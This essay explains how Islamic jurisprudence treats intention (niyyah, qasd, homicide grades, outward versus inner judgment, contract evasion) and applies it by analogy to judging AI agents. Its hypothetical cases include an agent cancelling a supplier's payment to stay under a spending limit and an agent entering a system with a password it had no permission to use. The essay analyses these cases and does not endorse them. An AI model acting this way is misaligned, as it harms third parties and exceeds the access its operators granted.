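# Intention in Islamic Law and the Judging of AI Agents' Actions

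## Intention in Islamic law, and the question AI agents raise

Islamic jurisprudence (*fiqh*) has old and detailed rules on when a person's intention changes the judgment of an act and when only the harm counts. When an AI agent causes harm, someone likewise has to decide whether the agent's aim matters and how anyone could find out what it was. The jurists wrote for human beings who answer to a court and to God, so their rules do not automatically apply to software. But the rules distinguish between three things that are easily confused: what an act was directed at, why the doer wanted it, and what a judge can establish.

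An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions over many steps, such as running code, sending messages or paying bills, with little supervision. Suppose a company lets an agent handle its invoices, and the agent cancels a payment that a small supplier was counting on. The agent may have mistaken the invoice for a duplicate, or it may have cancelled the payment because that was the easiest way to stay under a monthly spending limit set in its instructions. Some of the evidence will come from the agent's stated reasons, which are what the model wrote about why it acted, either in its working notes before the act or in an explanation afterwards. Researchers call these reasons faithful when they describe what actually led to the act, which they don't always do. Evidence may also come from the model's internals, the numerical activity inside the model, which researchers can partly read and alter.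 A human judge hears confessions and excuses, which are a little like stated reasons, but has no comparable access to what happens inside a defendant's head.

### Fiqh and the maxim on intention

The word *fiqh* originally meant the understanding of religious texts. By the tenth century it meant jurisprudence, the work of deriving legal norms from revelation, according to Johansen's *The Changing Limits of Contingency in the History of Muslim Law* (2013). The jurists' main sources were the Qur'an and the hadith, the reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. The four Sunni schools of law, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, are named after the scholars they treat as founders, and Shi'i jurists have their own schools. Jurists disagreed within schools as well as between them, and they accepted this disagreement. Most rules therefore need to be attributed to a particular school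 or jurist rather than to Islamic law as a whole.

Fiqh also distinguishes acts of worship from transactions. Acts of worship, such as prayer and fasting, are between a person and God, while transactions cover what people do to and with one another. Intention plays a different role in each category.

Most of the discussion draws on the hadith of intentions, which begins, in the translation given in *Agents of Grace* (Mian 2022), "Actions are indeed [evaluated] according to intentions." The bracketed verb is not in the Arabic. The rest of the hadith gives an example. Some believers migrated to Medina for the sake of God and His Messenger, while others went for worldly gain or to marry, and each migration counts as a migration towards whatever the migrant sought. Commentators add that Muhammad may have had in mind a particular man who made the same journey as the others, but did so to marry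 a woman named Umm Qays.

Jurists drew from this hadith the maxim that matters go by their purposes. *Uncovering the Bedrock* (Abu-Ghudda, 2021), a primer on such maxims, places it first among five that all the schools accept. It is also one of the ninety-nine maxims that open the Majalla, the civil code based on Hanafi law that the Ottoman Empire issued in the late nineteenth century. Article 2 reads, in English, "A matter is determined according to intention", and explains that the effect of a transaction must conform to its object. This narrows the hadith a good deal, since Muhammad's example concerned what a migrant earns with God, whereas the article governs how judges treat people's dealings.

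The maxim has exceptions too. A contract made in jest is not binding, but Muhammad gave effect to certain words of marriage and divorce even when the speaker was joking. Abu-Ghudda reports that, because of such exceptions, some jurists refused to base rulings on maxims and used them only to organise rulings they already had. Quoting article 2 would therefore not be enough to settle the case of the cancelled invoice.

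### What niyyah does in worship

Intention in its strictest sense is *niyyah*, the purpose in the heart that determines which act a person has performed. Washing is the standard example. A man may wash his face, arms and feet and wipe his head to cool down, and these are also the movements of the ablution that Muslims perform before prayer. Most Sunni schools hold that he has not performed ablution, because he did not intend to. The Hanafis are the exception, as Johansen notes. They do not require niyyah for ritual purity, so in their view the man may pray without washing again.

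Powers (2006) argues in *Intent in Islamic Law*, drawing on medieval Sunni rule books, that jurists treated intent as a defining element of many acts. Yahia (2006) explains in a review of the book that in worship, niyyah (intention) distinguishes a sacred act from an ordinary one and one rite from another. At dawn, for example, a Muslim may pray two cycles as an obligation or as a voluntary extra, and the two prayers look identical. According to Abu-Ghudda, someone who does not intend the obligatory prayer must still perform it afterwards, whereas reciting the Qur'an needs no such intention because no other act looks like it.

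The purpose must also be specific. *Islamic Laws*, a manual of rulings on the website of the Shi'i authority Ali al-Sistani, states that a prayer is invalid if the worshipper intends to pray four cycles without settling whether it is the noon or the afternoon prayer. The purpose must accompany the act as well, though scholars disagree about what that involves. Powers takes the jurists to mean only that the object of the worshipper's purpose must not change partway through. Yahia thinks this requires too little and that niyyah in prayer includes sustained attention.

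Intention is formed in the heart. SeekersGuidance's *How Should I Formulate Intentions for Worship?* quotes the Shafi'i jurist al-Khatib al-Shirbini, who reports a consensus that spoken words do not suffice while the heart is heedless. Saying the wrong words does no harm, so a worshipper who means the dawn prayer but says "noon" has prayed the dawn prayer. A Shi'i lesson on prayer, makarem.ir's *Salat۱۸*, adds that the worshipper need not rehearse any formula, so long as he could say what he was doing if asked.

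That test works for people because an honest answer normally comes from the purpose it describes. It would be a poor test for an AI agent, because a language model can produce a fluent answer to "what are you doing?" whether or not the answer is connected to what led to the act. Al-Shirbini's worshipper, whose words and purpose differ, is the closer parallel. This is only an analogy, and the jurists' authority does not extend to it, because they were writing about prayer.

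### Niyyah, qasd and motive

Outside worship, the more useful word is *qasd* (aim or deliberateness), which means directing an act at a result. Jurists rely on it in contracts and in injuries, where the grading of killings depends on it. Motive is the further reason for wanting the result. A man who sells his house has the qasd of selling it, and his motive may be to pay a debt or to spite his heirs. The distinction is useful in the invoice case, where the agent directed its act at cancelling a payment in both explanations of what it did. In one explanation, it cancelled the payment to stay under a spending limit. It did not aim at the supplier's loss in either.

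The jurists' usage is looser than this. Mian quotes the early mystic al-Muhasibi (d. 857), who gave niyyah two meanings: the resolve to do a particular act, and doing something while wanting something from it. Muhammad Abdullah Draz, a twentieth-century Egyptian scholar, distinguished these as the "what" and the "why" of an act. But Abu Hamid al-Ghazali (1058–1111), the theologian and jurist whose account of intention became a classic, said he would use niyyah, qasd and *irada* (will or desire) interchangeably. Readers of a translation therefore have to work out from context which sense of "intention" is meant.

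### Al-Ghazali's account

Al-Ghazali discusses intention in the thirty-seventh book of his *Ihya' 'ulum al-din*, a large work on the religious life. He says an action requires three things in order, which the English translation (Ghazzali, *Revival of Religious Learnings*) calls knowledge, will and strength. A person must know about a thing to want it, and must want it to be moved to act. He must also be strong enough to act, since someone may gladly eat but lack the strength to. Mian finds both desire and resolve in the middle step, will. A longing is at first only a "motivating aim", and it becomes an "intended object" once knowledge, resolve and bodily ability accompany it. Knowledge can also change desire, as when a patient comes to want a bitter syrup after learning that it works.

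A single act can have several motives, and al-Ghazali sorts the combinations by what each motive contributes. A man who runs from a wild beast has one motive. A man who gives money to a poor relative may have two strong ones, pity for the poor and kindness to kin. Two weak motives can also produce an act that neither would have produced alone, or a weak motive can assist a strong one. These are claims about what a person would have done had one motive been missing, and an onlooker cannot check them. Such claims are somewhat easier to check for an AI agent, since researchers can remove the spending limit from its instructions and run the same case again.

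Al-Ghazali also denies that anyone can create an intention by announcing it. In Mian's retelling, a man who has eaten far too much may say he desires the dish in front of him, but saying so doesn't give him an appetite. For al-Ghazali, intention follows from what a person already knows and cares about, and ultimately from God's grace.

Al-Ghazali's best-known rule is that a good intention never makes a wrong act right. He divides acts into obedience, disobedience and the permitted, and holds that the hadith of intentions does not apply to acts of disobedience. His example is a man who gives a highway robber a sword and a horse, then explains that he meant only to be generous and hoped the robber would fight in God's cause. Al-Ghazali says the jurists agree that the gift is forbidden. The argument also passed into Shi'i writing. *On Intention* (Kashani, 2019), a translation from the seventeenth-century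 scholar Fayd Kashani, uses the same example and adds that the giver had a duty to look into what the robber was going to do with the weapons. Kashani accepts ignorance as an excuse only from a recent convert who has not yet had time to learn.

A bad intention can spoil a good act. The Qur'an (9:107) condemns a group in Medina who built a mosque to divide the believers and swore that they had "intended only the best". Intention can also make a permitted act either meritorious or sinful. Wearing perfume earns merit when a man does it out of respect for the mosque, but is a sin when he does it to show off his wealth.

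For an AI agent, much would therefore depend on how the act is classified before its aims are considered. By al-Ghazali's reasoning, a wish to be helpful would not excuse entering the invoice system with a password the agent had no permission to use. Cancelling an invoice is ordinary business, so its purpose would still count. But al-Ghazali was writing about sin and merit, which is a separate matter from whether the supplier gets its money back.

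### Outward and inner judgment

Jurists mark that separation by distinguishing outward judgment (*qada'*), which is what a court may rule on the evidence, from inner judgment (*diyanah*), which is what holds between a person and God. Abu-Ghudda illustrates the two with lost property. A woman picks up a purse in the street. If she means to keep it safe for its owner, she is a trustee and pays only if she damages it deliberately or through neglect. If she means to keep it for herself, she is a usurper and must pay for any loss, even one she could not have prevented. The judge presumes that she meant to return it until evidence shows otherwise. Suppose she meant to steal it but nobody can prove this, and the purse burns in an accidental fire. The court will find that she owes nothing, but she still owes the full value before God and sins if she does not pay it.

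So a ruling can be legally correct and still be wrong about what the person intended. Jurists accepted this but kept arguing over how far a judge may infer intention from outward signs. *Indexing the Self* (Messick, 2001) describes determining intent as fundamental to the work of sharia courts, from contracts to criminal cases, and as a subject on which jurists disagree.

The outward half of the pair applies fairly easily to AI agents, since a court or a company can rule on logs and notes as it would on any other evidence. It is much less clear that the inner half applies, because there may be no fact about what the agent really intended that the ruling could get wrong.

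### Three views of AI agents

People who doubt that there is any such fact tend to hold that only those who built, deployed or instructed an agent answer for what it does. They can draw on the idea of legal capacity in fiqh, which Johansen ties to puberty and sound reasoning and which no software has. Some Muslims have already said something similar about chatbots. *AI, Authority, and Intention in Religious Decision Making* (McGrail, 2024) reports a survey of fifty Muslims in Singapore, several of whom argued that an AI could not convert to Islam, partly because it would have no soul and no genuine convictions. Several religious teachers told McGrail that believers could work around a chatbot's lack of niyyah by treating its output as a starting point and checking it against traditional sources, so that the intention is the user's. These conversations were about religious guidance, though,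 not agents that cancel payments. A system could lack niyyah in the sense that worship requires and still direct its acts at results.

Others think intention should not affect compensation, because the supplier has lost money whatever the agent was doing. Fiqh calls this kind of debt *daman*, liability to make good a loss whether or not the person who caused it sinned. Even a wholly accidental killing requires the payment of blood money. Someone can hold this view and also believe that only people are answerable, because a rule that bases compensation on outcomes does not by itself determine who must pay.

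The most ambitious view is that an agent's own intention can be defined by how its choices depend on results. Suppose the agent would have left the invoice alone if cancelling it hadn't reduced the month's spending. Then its aim, in a functional sense, was to keep spending down, whether or not it experiences anything. This kind of intention is much closer to qasd than to niyyah. This view also requires the strongest evidence, since an accuser has to show what the agent would have done in circumstances that never arose.

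## How deliberate, mistaken and indirect harm are graded

Jurists worked out the effects of intention most fully for killing. Depending on what the killer was aiming at, he could be executed, his relatives could owe a hundred camels, or no one might be liable. These grades do not apply directly to an agent that cancels a payment, since no one has died. But in homicide the jurists had to spell out what separates a deliberate act from a mistake, and both of these from a harm that someone caused only indirectly.

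Jurists began with two verses of the Qur'an. Under 4:92, a believer who kills another believer by mistake must free a believing slave and pay compensation to the victim's family, unless the family gives it up as charity. A killer who cannot free a slave must fast for two months in a row. Under 4:93, anyone who deliberately kills a believer faces hell and the anger of God. That verse sets no payment or court penalty, so jurists turned for those to 2:178, which allows retaliation for the dead and lets the victim's side forgo it.

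### The five Hanafi grades

Al-Shaybani (d. 805), a student of Abu Hanifa whose books became the basic texts of the Hanafi school, divided killing into three grades (translated in Toft 2020, *Revaluing the Price of Blood*). A killing is deliberate if the killer strikes the victim on purpose with a weapon, and quasi-deliberate if the killer strikes on purpose but with something like a cane, a whip or a stone. It is mistaken if the killer aims at one thing and hits the victim instead. By the early eleventh century, Hanafi writers had added two more grades, for killings "equivalent to mistake" and killings by indirect cause.

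The quasi-deliberate grade depends on distinguishing the intent to strike from the intent to kill. A man who beats his neighbour to death with a cane certainly meant to hit him, but the jurists did not assume that he meant to kill him, because people don't usually kill with canes. They used the weapon as evidence of intent because intent can't be observed directly. Hanafis recognised this middle grade only when the victim died, and classed non-fatal injuries as either deliberate or mistaken.

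The standard example of a killing equivalent to mistake is a sleeper who rolls onto a child and suffocates it. The sleeper aimed at nothing, so the death was not strictly a mistake. But the movement of the sleeper's body killed the child directly, and the Hanafis gave the death the same consequences as a mistake.

In the last grade the killer never touches the victim. For example, someone digs a well in a public road or leaves a rock there, and a passer-by falls and dies. Jurists call a person whose own act produces the harm the direct agent (*mubashir*), and a person who sets up the conditions for it the indirect cause (*mutasabbib*). The Hanafis limited the liability of indirect causes because it would otherwise extend to people as remote as the seller of the digger's shovel. The digger is liable for the death only if he dug without permission on land that was not his and the victim did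 not know the well was there. When a death has both a direct agent and an indirect cause, a maxim listed in Zakariyah's *Applications of Legal Maxims in Islamic Criminal Law* (2009) places responsibility on the direct agent. If one man digs a well and another pushes a traveller into it, the man who pushed him is responsible for the death.

Toft takes the consequences of each grade mainly from Damad Efendi, an Ottoman chief judge who finished his commentary on Hanafi law in 1666.

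| Grade | Typical case | What the victim's heirs may claim | Who pays | Expiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate (*'amd*) | Striking a man with a sword | Retaliation, unless they pardon the killer or agree a settlement | The killer alone, if they settle | No |
| Quasi-deliberate (*shibh 'amd*) | Striking a man with a cane | Blood money, in the heavier composition | The kin group | Yes |
| Mistaken (*khata'*) | Shooting at game and hitting a man | Blood money, in the lighter composition | The kin group | Yes |
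| Equivalent to mistake | Rolling onto a child while asleep | Blood money, in the lighter composition | The kin group | Yes |
| By indirect cause | Digging a well in a public road | Blood money, in the lighter composition | The kin group | No |

In the first four grades the killer also loses any right to inherit from the victim. The well-digger keeps his.

Malik ibn Anas (d. 795), the founder of the Maliki school, rejected the quasi-deliberate class because the Qur'an mentions only deliberate killing and mistake. Some of his followers accepted it, but Anderson (1951), in *Homicide in Islamic Law*, reports that they usually allowed retaliation anyway, so the classification made little difference to the penalty. Only a few wanted blood money and no retaliation. Others kept the term for killings by a parent or grandparent that would count as deliberate if anyone else had committed them. A man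 who killed with a cane could therefore be executed under a Maliki judge, while under a Hanafi judge his relatives would owe blood money.

### Retaliation, blood money and the kin group

The right to retaliation (*qisas*) for a deliberate killing belongs to the victim's heirs. They may insist on the killer's execution or pardon him, and a single heir's pardon is enough to prevent the execution. Shafi'i jurists let heirs who pardon take the fixed blood money instead. But the Hanafis held that a deliberate killing gives the heirs only a right to retaliation, because no sum of money is equivalent to a human being. Under this rule, heirs who want money must negotiate with the killer, who pays any sum they agree on from his own wealth.

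Blood money (*diyah*) for the other grades is a hundred camels, and the grade affects which camels are owed. For a mistaken killing, al-Shaybani's text requires twenty animals from each of five classes: females of four, three, two and one years, and males of one year. For a quasi-deliberate killing, it requires twenty-five from each of the four female classes, which excludes the males, the cheapest animals. Al-Shaybani himself wanted an even heavier payment for this grade, with forty of the hundred camels pregnant.

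People who did not keep camels paid 10,000 silver dirhams or 1,000 gold dinars, and there was no heavier rate in coin. For a townsman, beating someone to death with a cane therefore led to the same payment as shooting someone by accident. The expiation and the loss of inheritance were also the same, though the difference in aim still counted before God.

The fixed sums for lesser injuries also did not depend on blame. According to Toft, al-Shaybani awarded full blood money to a man whose beard never grew back after someone shaved it, the same amount as for a life or for a blow that destroyed a person's mind. The full sum was due for the complete loss of a bodily function or feature. Toft sees this as a practical choice, because a court that weighed every injury on its own merits would take far longer and depend more on the feelings of the people involved.

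The killer's kin group (*'aqilah*) pays the blood money over three years for every grade below deliberate killing. Hanafi jurists capped each member's share at three or four dirhams, so a payment of 10,000 dirhams required at least 2,500 people. When a tribe was too small, the jurists added the tribes most closely related to it. A soldier's group was the other men on the army payroll rather than his relatives, and a craftsman's could be the members of his craft. A killer with no group paid the blood money himself, although the public treasury might pay it if he was Muslim.

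Damad Efendi reasoned that members who share the cost will restrain one another. A large group is also more likely than a single killer to have the money. But the arrangement conflicts with the Qur'anic principle that nobody bears another's burden (6:164), as Tsafrir shows in *Collective Liability in Islam*. The Shafi'i jurist al-Juwayni (d. 1085) wrote that jurists all agreed the arrangement departed from the general rule, under which the offender alone would pay even for an accident. The Maliki scholar al-Nafrawi (d. 1713) defended it simply as a pre-Islamic custom that Muhammad had confirmed. In Tsafrir's account, jurists reduced the conflict without removing it, by narrowing what the group owed and widening what the killer owed.

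The rule may have had little force in some places. Ebussuud, the Ottoman chief jurisconsult who died in 1574, said that there were no such groups in the lands he knew, and Toft found no Ottoman court record of a payment imposed on one. As doctrine, though, the rule separates who did the killing from who pays for it, since most of the people it makes liable neither acted nor aimed at anything.

### Two kinds of mistake

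In archery, the Arabic word for mistake (*khata'*) means missing the target. Hanafi jurists recognised two kinds of mistake. A hunter may shoot at a deer and hit a man hidden in the bushes, which is a mistake in the act. Or he may take a man for a deer and hit what he aimed at, which is a mistake in belief. Both hunters shot on purpose, but each killing counts as a mistake because the hunter meant to shoot something he was entitled to shoot. The same reasoning covers a soldier who strikes at an enemy in battle and kills someone whom the law protects.

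A mistake in this sense is therefore an act with *qasd* that reaches the wrong object, unlike an act with no aim, such as the sleeper's. The invoice case can go wrong in the same two ways. An agent that mistakes the supplier's invoice for a duplicate and cancels it resembles the hunter who takes a man for a deer. An agent that correctly identifies a duplicate but cancels the entry next to it resembles the hunter whose arrow misses.

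The cancelled payment is harder to grade under the other explanation, the spending limit. In that case the agent cancelled the right invoice on purpose, and the closest parallel is the man with the cane, who intended the blow but not the death. But the Hanafis applied that grade only to killing, so we can use the parallel to describe the agent's act but not to grade it.

### Forgetfulness and duress

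Zakariyah groups forgetfulness with ignorance, coercion and mistake, as conditions in which act and intention do not coincide. The usual authority is a hadith in Ibn Majah's collection, in which God overlooks what Muhammad's community does by mistake, through forgetfulness or under compulsion. In worship, forgetting can excuse a person completely. Most schools hold that someone who forgets he is fasting during Ramadan and eats has not broken his fast, although Malik required him to make up the day. Forgetting excuses much less in dealings between people. Someone who forgets a debt may be free of sin until he remembers, but he still owes it.

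Duress is more complicated, because a person who gives in to a threat still acts knowingly and on purpose. Suppose one man threatens to kill another unless he kills a third. Islamic Law Blog's *The Art and Science of Keeping the Peace* describes a Hanafi doctrine in which the man who gives in bears the sin of killing, because his heart consented, but the coercer is liable for the murder. If the person under threat is a child, the coercer alone bears both the sin and the liability.

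A threat is enough only if it comes from someone the killer would naturally fear to disobey. According to Anderson, Abu Hanifa seems to have thought that only threats from the ruler and his representatives qualified. Later Hanafis accepted threats from other people too. Many jurists outside the school would have both the person who made the threat and the killer face retaliation, since one forced the killing and the other chose to take the victim's life rather than lose his own.

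The Hanafis were much less willing to let duress undo a legal act. They held that a man who pronounces a divorce under threat is divorced. According to Islamic Law Blog, the jurists wanted to protect social peace, so they were slow to impose liability for harm and equally slow to accept that an act which looked valid had been involuntary.

### Sin, punishment and payment

These cases show that whether a killer sinned, whether he faces retaliation and whether anyone pays are separate matters. A mistaken killer does not face retaliation, and most jurists think he has not sinned by killing, but his kin group pays blood money and he owes expiation (*kaffarah*), which is the freeing of a slave or the fast. The man who kills under duress has sinned but is not liable. The well-digger sinned by obstructing the road, not by killing, so he owes no expiation, but the victim's family still receives blood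 money.

The Hanafi jurist al-Sarakhsi (d. 1090) explained that a mistaken killer owes both blood money and expiation because a life is inviolable in two respects. The blood money satisfies the victim's right, and the expiation satisfies God's. Tsafrir notes that the victim's relatives can therefore waive the blood money but cannot release the killer from the expiation.

The explanation leaves a puzzle, which Powers (2007) examines in *Offending Heaven and Earth*. Expiation is supposed to be an antidote to sin, yet jurists required it of the mistaken killer, who had committed none. Some Hanafis avoided the difficulty by saying that he frees a slave to thank his benefactor rather than to atone. Hanafi law requires no expiation from the deliberate killer, because the Hanafis thought his sin too grave for it and left him to repent. Al-Shafi'i disagreed and required expiation from him too. Powers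 concludes that jurists did not consistently treat freeing a slave as a remedy for sin. In the Hanafi grades, expiation cannot serve as a measure of guilt, because neither the deliberate killer, whose sin is the worst, nor the killer whose link to the death is most remote owes it.

Al-Qarafi (d. 1285), a Maliki jurist in Egypt, gave a more general account that distinguished two kinds of legal rule. Rules of the first kind set out what a responsible person must, may or must not do, and bind him only if he can know about them and comply. Rules of the second kind attach a result to a cause. When a man dies, his heirs inherit even if they haven't heard of his death, and anyone who damages another's property, even a child, owes compensation. Liability for killing belongs to the second kind, so one might expect the killer's state of mind not to matter.

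But al-Qarafi made intention (*qasd*) a condition of the severest penalties, though not of liability in general. He said that retaliation requires knowledge, ability and *qasd*, as do the fixed punishments that the Qur'an and hadith lay down for certain offences. For example, a man who drinks wine thinking it is vinegar does not receive the punishment for drinking. Al-Qarafi's reason was God's mercy towards a person who "does not aim at wrongdoing".

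### The erring jurist and the untrained physician

Competence also matters. In a well-known hadith recorded by both al-Bukhari and Muslim, a judge who exerts himself to reach the right ruling earns two rewards from God if he is correct and one if he is mistaken. Jurists applied this to their own legal reasoning. Al-Nawawi (d. 1277), a leading Shafi'i, reports general agreement that it covers only those qualified to judge. An ignorant man who guesses at a ruling sins even if he guesses correctly.

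Under the other hadith, from Abu Dawud's collection, a person who practises medicine without being known for it is liable for the harm. Al-Khattabi (d. 998), who wrote a commentary on the collection, said that such a person owes blood money if the patient dies. He does not face retaliation, because the patient agreed to the treatment. Most jurists said his kin group should pay the blood money. He is liable even if he wished to heal, because he did wrong by taking on work he had not learned to do.

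A trained physician who has permission and follows accepted practice is generally not liable if the patient dies. But a slip of the hand is an ordinary mistake, and even an expert must pay for it. Toft mentions a circumcision surgeon in Ottoman Bursa who accidentally cut off the end of a boy's penis in 1535. The boy's father recovered 42,000 aspers. At the Ottoman rate of the time, four aspers to the dirham, that was 10,500 dirhams, slightly more than the full blood money for a life.

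One hadith concerns a reward from God and the other a debt to a patient, but in both, competence comes before good intentions. By analogy, someone judging the cancelled payment would first ask whether the agent had been shown to handle invoices reliably, and then what it was trying to do.

### Whether homicide was a crime

Modern scholars disagree about whether Islamic law treated killing as a crime or a civil wrong (roughly, a wrong for which the injured side may sue). Many of them sort Islamic criminal law into three groups: offences with fixed penalties, offences that lead to retaliation or blood money, and offences that the authorities punish at their discretion. The Egyptian lawyer Abd al-Qadir Awda popularised this scheme, which classes killing as a crime, in the 1950s. Toft argues that it misrepresents the jurists, and that their books treated killing as a civil wrong and retaliation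 as a form of repayment. On this view, punishing killers for the sake of public order was left to the ruler, who had wide discretion that could extend to the death penalty. Toft concludes that criminal law proper belonged to particular states, such as the Ottoman Empire.

Much of the evidence for this comes from how jurists wrote about money. They discussed killing together with lesser injuries and damages, and they used the same term, *daman*, for liability for lost property and even for a deliberate killer's liability. They also barred the parties from settling a mistaken killing for more than the fixed blood money. The sum was a debt of a known amount, so a larger payment in the same currency would count as forbidden interest, although payment in grain was acceptable.

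Court records are consistent with this. In December 1579 a falconer named Satılmış confessed at Üsküdar, opposite Istanbul, that he had stabbed a man called Ali during a quarrel in a stable. The court recorded his confession and the witnesses' names, but no sentence. Toft found this pattern repeatedly in the Ottoman registers. The judges seem to have done only what the people who came to court asked them to do.

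Wright (2019), in *Homicide and Islamic Criminal Law in 19th Century Muslim Jurisdictions*, discusses the same feature but keeps the word "crime". For Wright, killing was a crime against the victim's family instead of the state, and the family decided whether to seek execution, take blood money or forgive. In British India the colonial state took over the right to prosecute, which Wright considers contrary to the norms of fiqh. Wright and Toft disagree here partly over vocabulary, since both say that the decisive choice belonged to the family.

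Other evidence is harder to reconcile with Toft's view. The Hanafi jurist al-Kasani (d. 1191) called retaliation a punishment meant to protect life by deterring killers. He therefore exempted children and the insane, since punishment does not apply to them. He also said that retaliation exists to satisfy a private claim, which is why the heirs can pardon or settle. Tsafrir accordingly places homicide in a mixed class where the private right outweighs God's, as al-Sarakhsi did in his work on legal theory. Anderson had already described homicide as closer to a civil wrong than to a crime, but warned that no simple label would fit. One of his examples is a killing during a highway robbery, for which the ruler may execute the robber even if the heirs have pardoned him. Powers sees the rules on expiation as another reason to doubt the civil reading. Toft seems right about who controlled the case,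 but wrong to conclude that retaliation was not a punishment.

Toft also suggests that the Hanafi grades measure how closely an act is connected to a death, not how guilty the killer's mind was. On this reading, the *qasd* that a court looks for is only the outward purpose of striking the victim. If a man playfully swings a sword at a friend, expecting him to parry, and kills him, Toft suspects that a court would call the killing deliberate. By contrast, Rudolph Peters, a historian of Islamic criminal law, treats *qasd* as something like the guilty mind of English and American law.

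Toft admits to having found no jurist who explains the grades by causation, and the grades do not fit that idea well. An arrow that misses a deer and hits a man kills him just as directly as one aimed at him. A sleeper who smothers a child kills as directly as someone who breaks a skull with a cane, yet when blood money is paid in camels, the sleeper's relatives pay the lighter amount. Causation does explain why the well-digger comes last. The grades above him differ by aim, even if the court infers that aim entirely from outward evidence.

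## Outward form or real purpose: the dispute among the jurists

Jurists of every school accepted that a court grading a killing has to infer the killer's aim from things that witnesses can see. They disagreed about what to do when an act is outwardly in order but the circumstances suggest a different purpose. They disagreed most sharply over contracts that people arrange to get round a prohibition. Hanafi and Shafi'i jurists were generally readier than Maliki and Hanbali jurists to let such contracts stand.

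### The texts on outward judgment

Jurists who judged by appearances could cite Muhammad's rebuke to Usama ibn Zayd, a young Companion. According to *Sahih Muslim 96 a*, Usama caught a man during a raid and killed him with a spear, although the man had just said "There is no god but Allah". Usama said the man had spoken only out of fear of the weapon. Muhammad asked Usama whether he had torn open the man's heart to find out, and kept repeating the question until Usama wished he had become a Muslim only that day.

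Usama's guess was reasonable, since a man facing a spear has good reason to lie. Muhammad still objected to killing on that guess once the man had spoken the words that protect a life, so his rebuke was more than a warning against weak evidence.

In another report, about lawsuits (*Sahih al-Bukhari 7169*), Muhammad says that he is only human, that one litigant may argue more convincingly than another, and that he rules on what he hears. He adds that anyone who wins his brother's property through a mistaken ruling should not take it, because it is "a piece of Fire". This is the division between outward and inner judgment, since the ruling binds the parties in court but doesn't change who is entitled to the property. Abu Hanifa made an exception for marriage and divorce. He held that if a judge relied on false witnesses and declared a couple divorced, the couple was divorced before God too.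 Most other jurists, including his pupil al-Shaybani, disagreed.

After Muhammad's death, according to *Sahih al-Bukhari 2641*, the caliph 'Umar ibn al-Khattab said that revelation had sometimes exposed what people were hiding, but that it had ended, so "we judge you by the deeds you practice publicly". He would trust a person who did good openly and leave that person's secrets to God. He would not trust someone who did evil openly, even if that person claimed to have meant well. Appearances can therefore count against a person as well as protect him. Al-Bukhari placed the report in his book on witnesses, so 'Umar may have been thinking of whose testimony to accept, and jurists had to extend the principle to contracts.

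### Al-Shafi'i's argument in the Umm

Al-Shafi'i (d. 820), the founder of the Shafi'i school, made that extension in the *Umm*, his main legal work. Suppose a man buys a sword intending to kill someone with it. As translated in *The New Legalities of Islamic Contractual Interpretation*, al-Shafi'i says that the intention is inadmissible but "does not invalidate the sale". Only a contract's own terms can nullify it. The buyer has sinned, but he owns the sword and the seller is entitled to the price. Hanafi jurists took a similar view of sales that serve an illegal end. In both schools, the result changes if the parties state the unlawful purpose in the contract.

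Al-Shafi'i reasons that God alone knows what is hidden and has told people to judge one another by what appears. If anyone were entitled to judge intentions from clues, he says, it would have been Muhammad. *Contemporary Islamic Financing Modes between Contract Technicalities and Shariah Objectives* (Abozaid, 2010) quotes the passage.

Al-Shafi'i argued that even Muhammad did not judge people by what they concealed. Muhammad knew by revelation that some people in Medina were only pretending to be Muslims, yet he let them marry and inherit as Muslims. When a husband accused his wife of adultery, each of them swore the oaths that the Qur'an prescribes. Muhammad said that if her child looked like the alleged lover, the husband had told the truth. The child did look like the alleged lover, but Muhammad still did not punish her. Al-Shafi'i reasoned that if such a strong clue could not override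 her oaths, weaker clues should not undo a contract.

A judge who wrongly voids an honest sale takes property away from its owner. That is a reason not to accept weaker evidence in such cases, even if refusing to enforce a sale is much less serious than punishing someone for adultery. Abozaid also calls it an evil in itself that people could lose valid contracts because someone misjudged their intentions.

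Abozaid also warns against treating a valid contract as a permitted one. Hanafi and Shafi'i jurists could call a sale valid because a court should enforce it, but also forbidden because of what the parties wanted from it. Al-Ghazali drew the same distinction. All the schools consider purpose when they decide whether a person may make a contract in good conscience, so they mainly disagree about what a judge should do with the contract afterwards.

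### How a sign comes to stand for intention

A judge who relies on appearances may still be trying to establish intention. Under Article 68 of the Majalla, the Ottoman civil code, proof of a thing counts as the thing itself in what the English translation calls "obscure matters". The Arabic word translated as "obscure" means inward or hidden, and intention is an obvious example. Once the judge has established the outward sign, he does not need separate proof of the hidden thing.

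The weapon used in a homicide is the best-known sign of this kind. Al-Marghinani (d. 1197), who wrote a standard Hanafi manual, treated the use of an instrument that kills as the sign of a deliberate killing. Jurists then had to decide which instruments qualified.

Abu Hanifa required a weapon that cuts or pierces before a killer could face retaliation. Islamic Law Blog describes the cutting blade, usually a knife or sword, as the "natural murder weapon" in Hanafi law. A sharpened piece of wood or stone also qualified. A heavy stone did not, because people do not make stones for killing and the attacker might only have wanted to hurt his victim. This doubt ruled out retaliation, but the killer still owed blood money. Abu Hanifa took the same view of drowning.

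Abu Hanifa's two leading pupils, Abu Yusuf and al-Shaybani, asked whether the means was one that usually kills, as did Shafi'i and Hanbali jurists. Under this test, a man who drops a boulder on a sleeper's head or holds someone under water has killed deliberately, but one blow with a light cane still does not count as deliberate killing.

A case in Medina supports the pupils' view: a man crushed a girl's head between two stones, and Muhammad had him put to death in the same way. Abu Hanifa's defenders cited a hadith that sets blood money for a person killed with a whip or a stick. The hadith does not distinguish small sticks from large ones, so they applied it to heavy clubs too.

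Abu Hanifa's test spares some killers who obviously meant to kill, such as the man with the boulder, while his pupils' test may lead to the execution of someone who threw a heavy stone only to frighten the victim. The Hanafis limited the effect of Abu Hanifa's test in at least one kind of case. Although he would not allow retaliation for any single strangling, they let the authorities execute a repeat strangler as a danger to the public. Neither test requires the judge to find out what the particular killer was thinking.

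### Explicit and allusive words

In divorce, the sign is the words the husband speaks. He could end his marriage by pronouncing a divorce, and jurists divided the expressions he might use into explicit (*sarih*) and allusive (*kinaya*). "You are divorced" is explicit and takes effect without any inquiry into what the husband intended. "Go back to your family" is allusive, because he might be sending his wife home for a visit, so it counts as a divorce only if he meant it to.

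Jurists had a precedent for asking a speaker what he meant. A Companion named Rukana divorced his wife with a word that could mean a single divorce or a final one. Muhammad asked him what he had intended, Rukana swore that he had meant one divorce, and Muhammad let him take her back.

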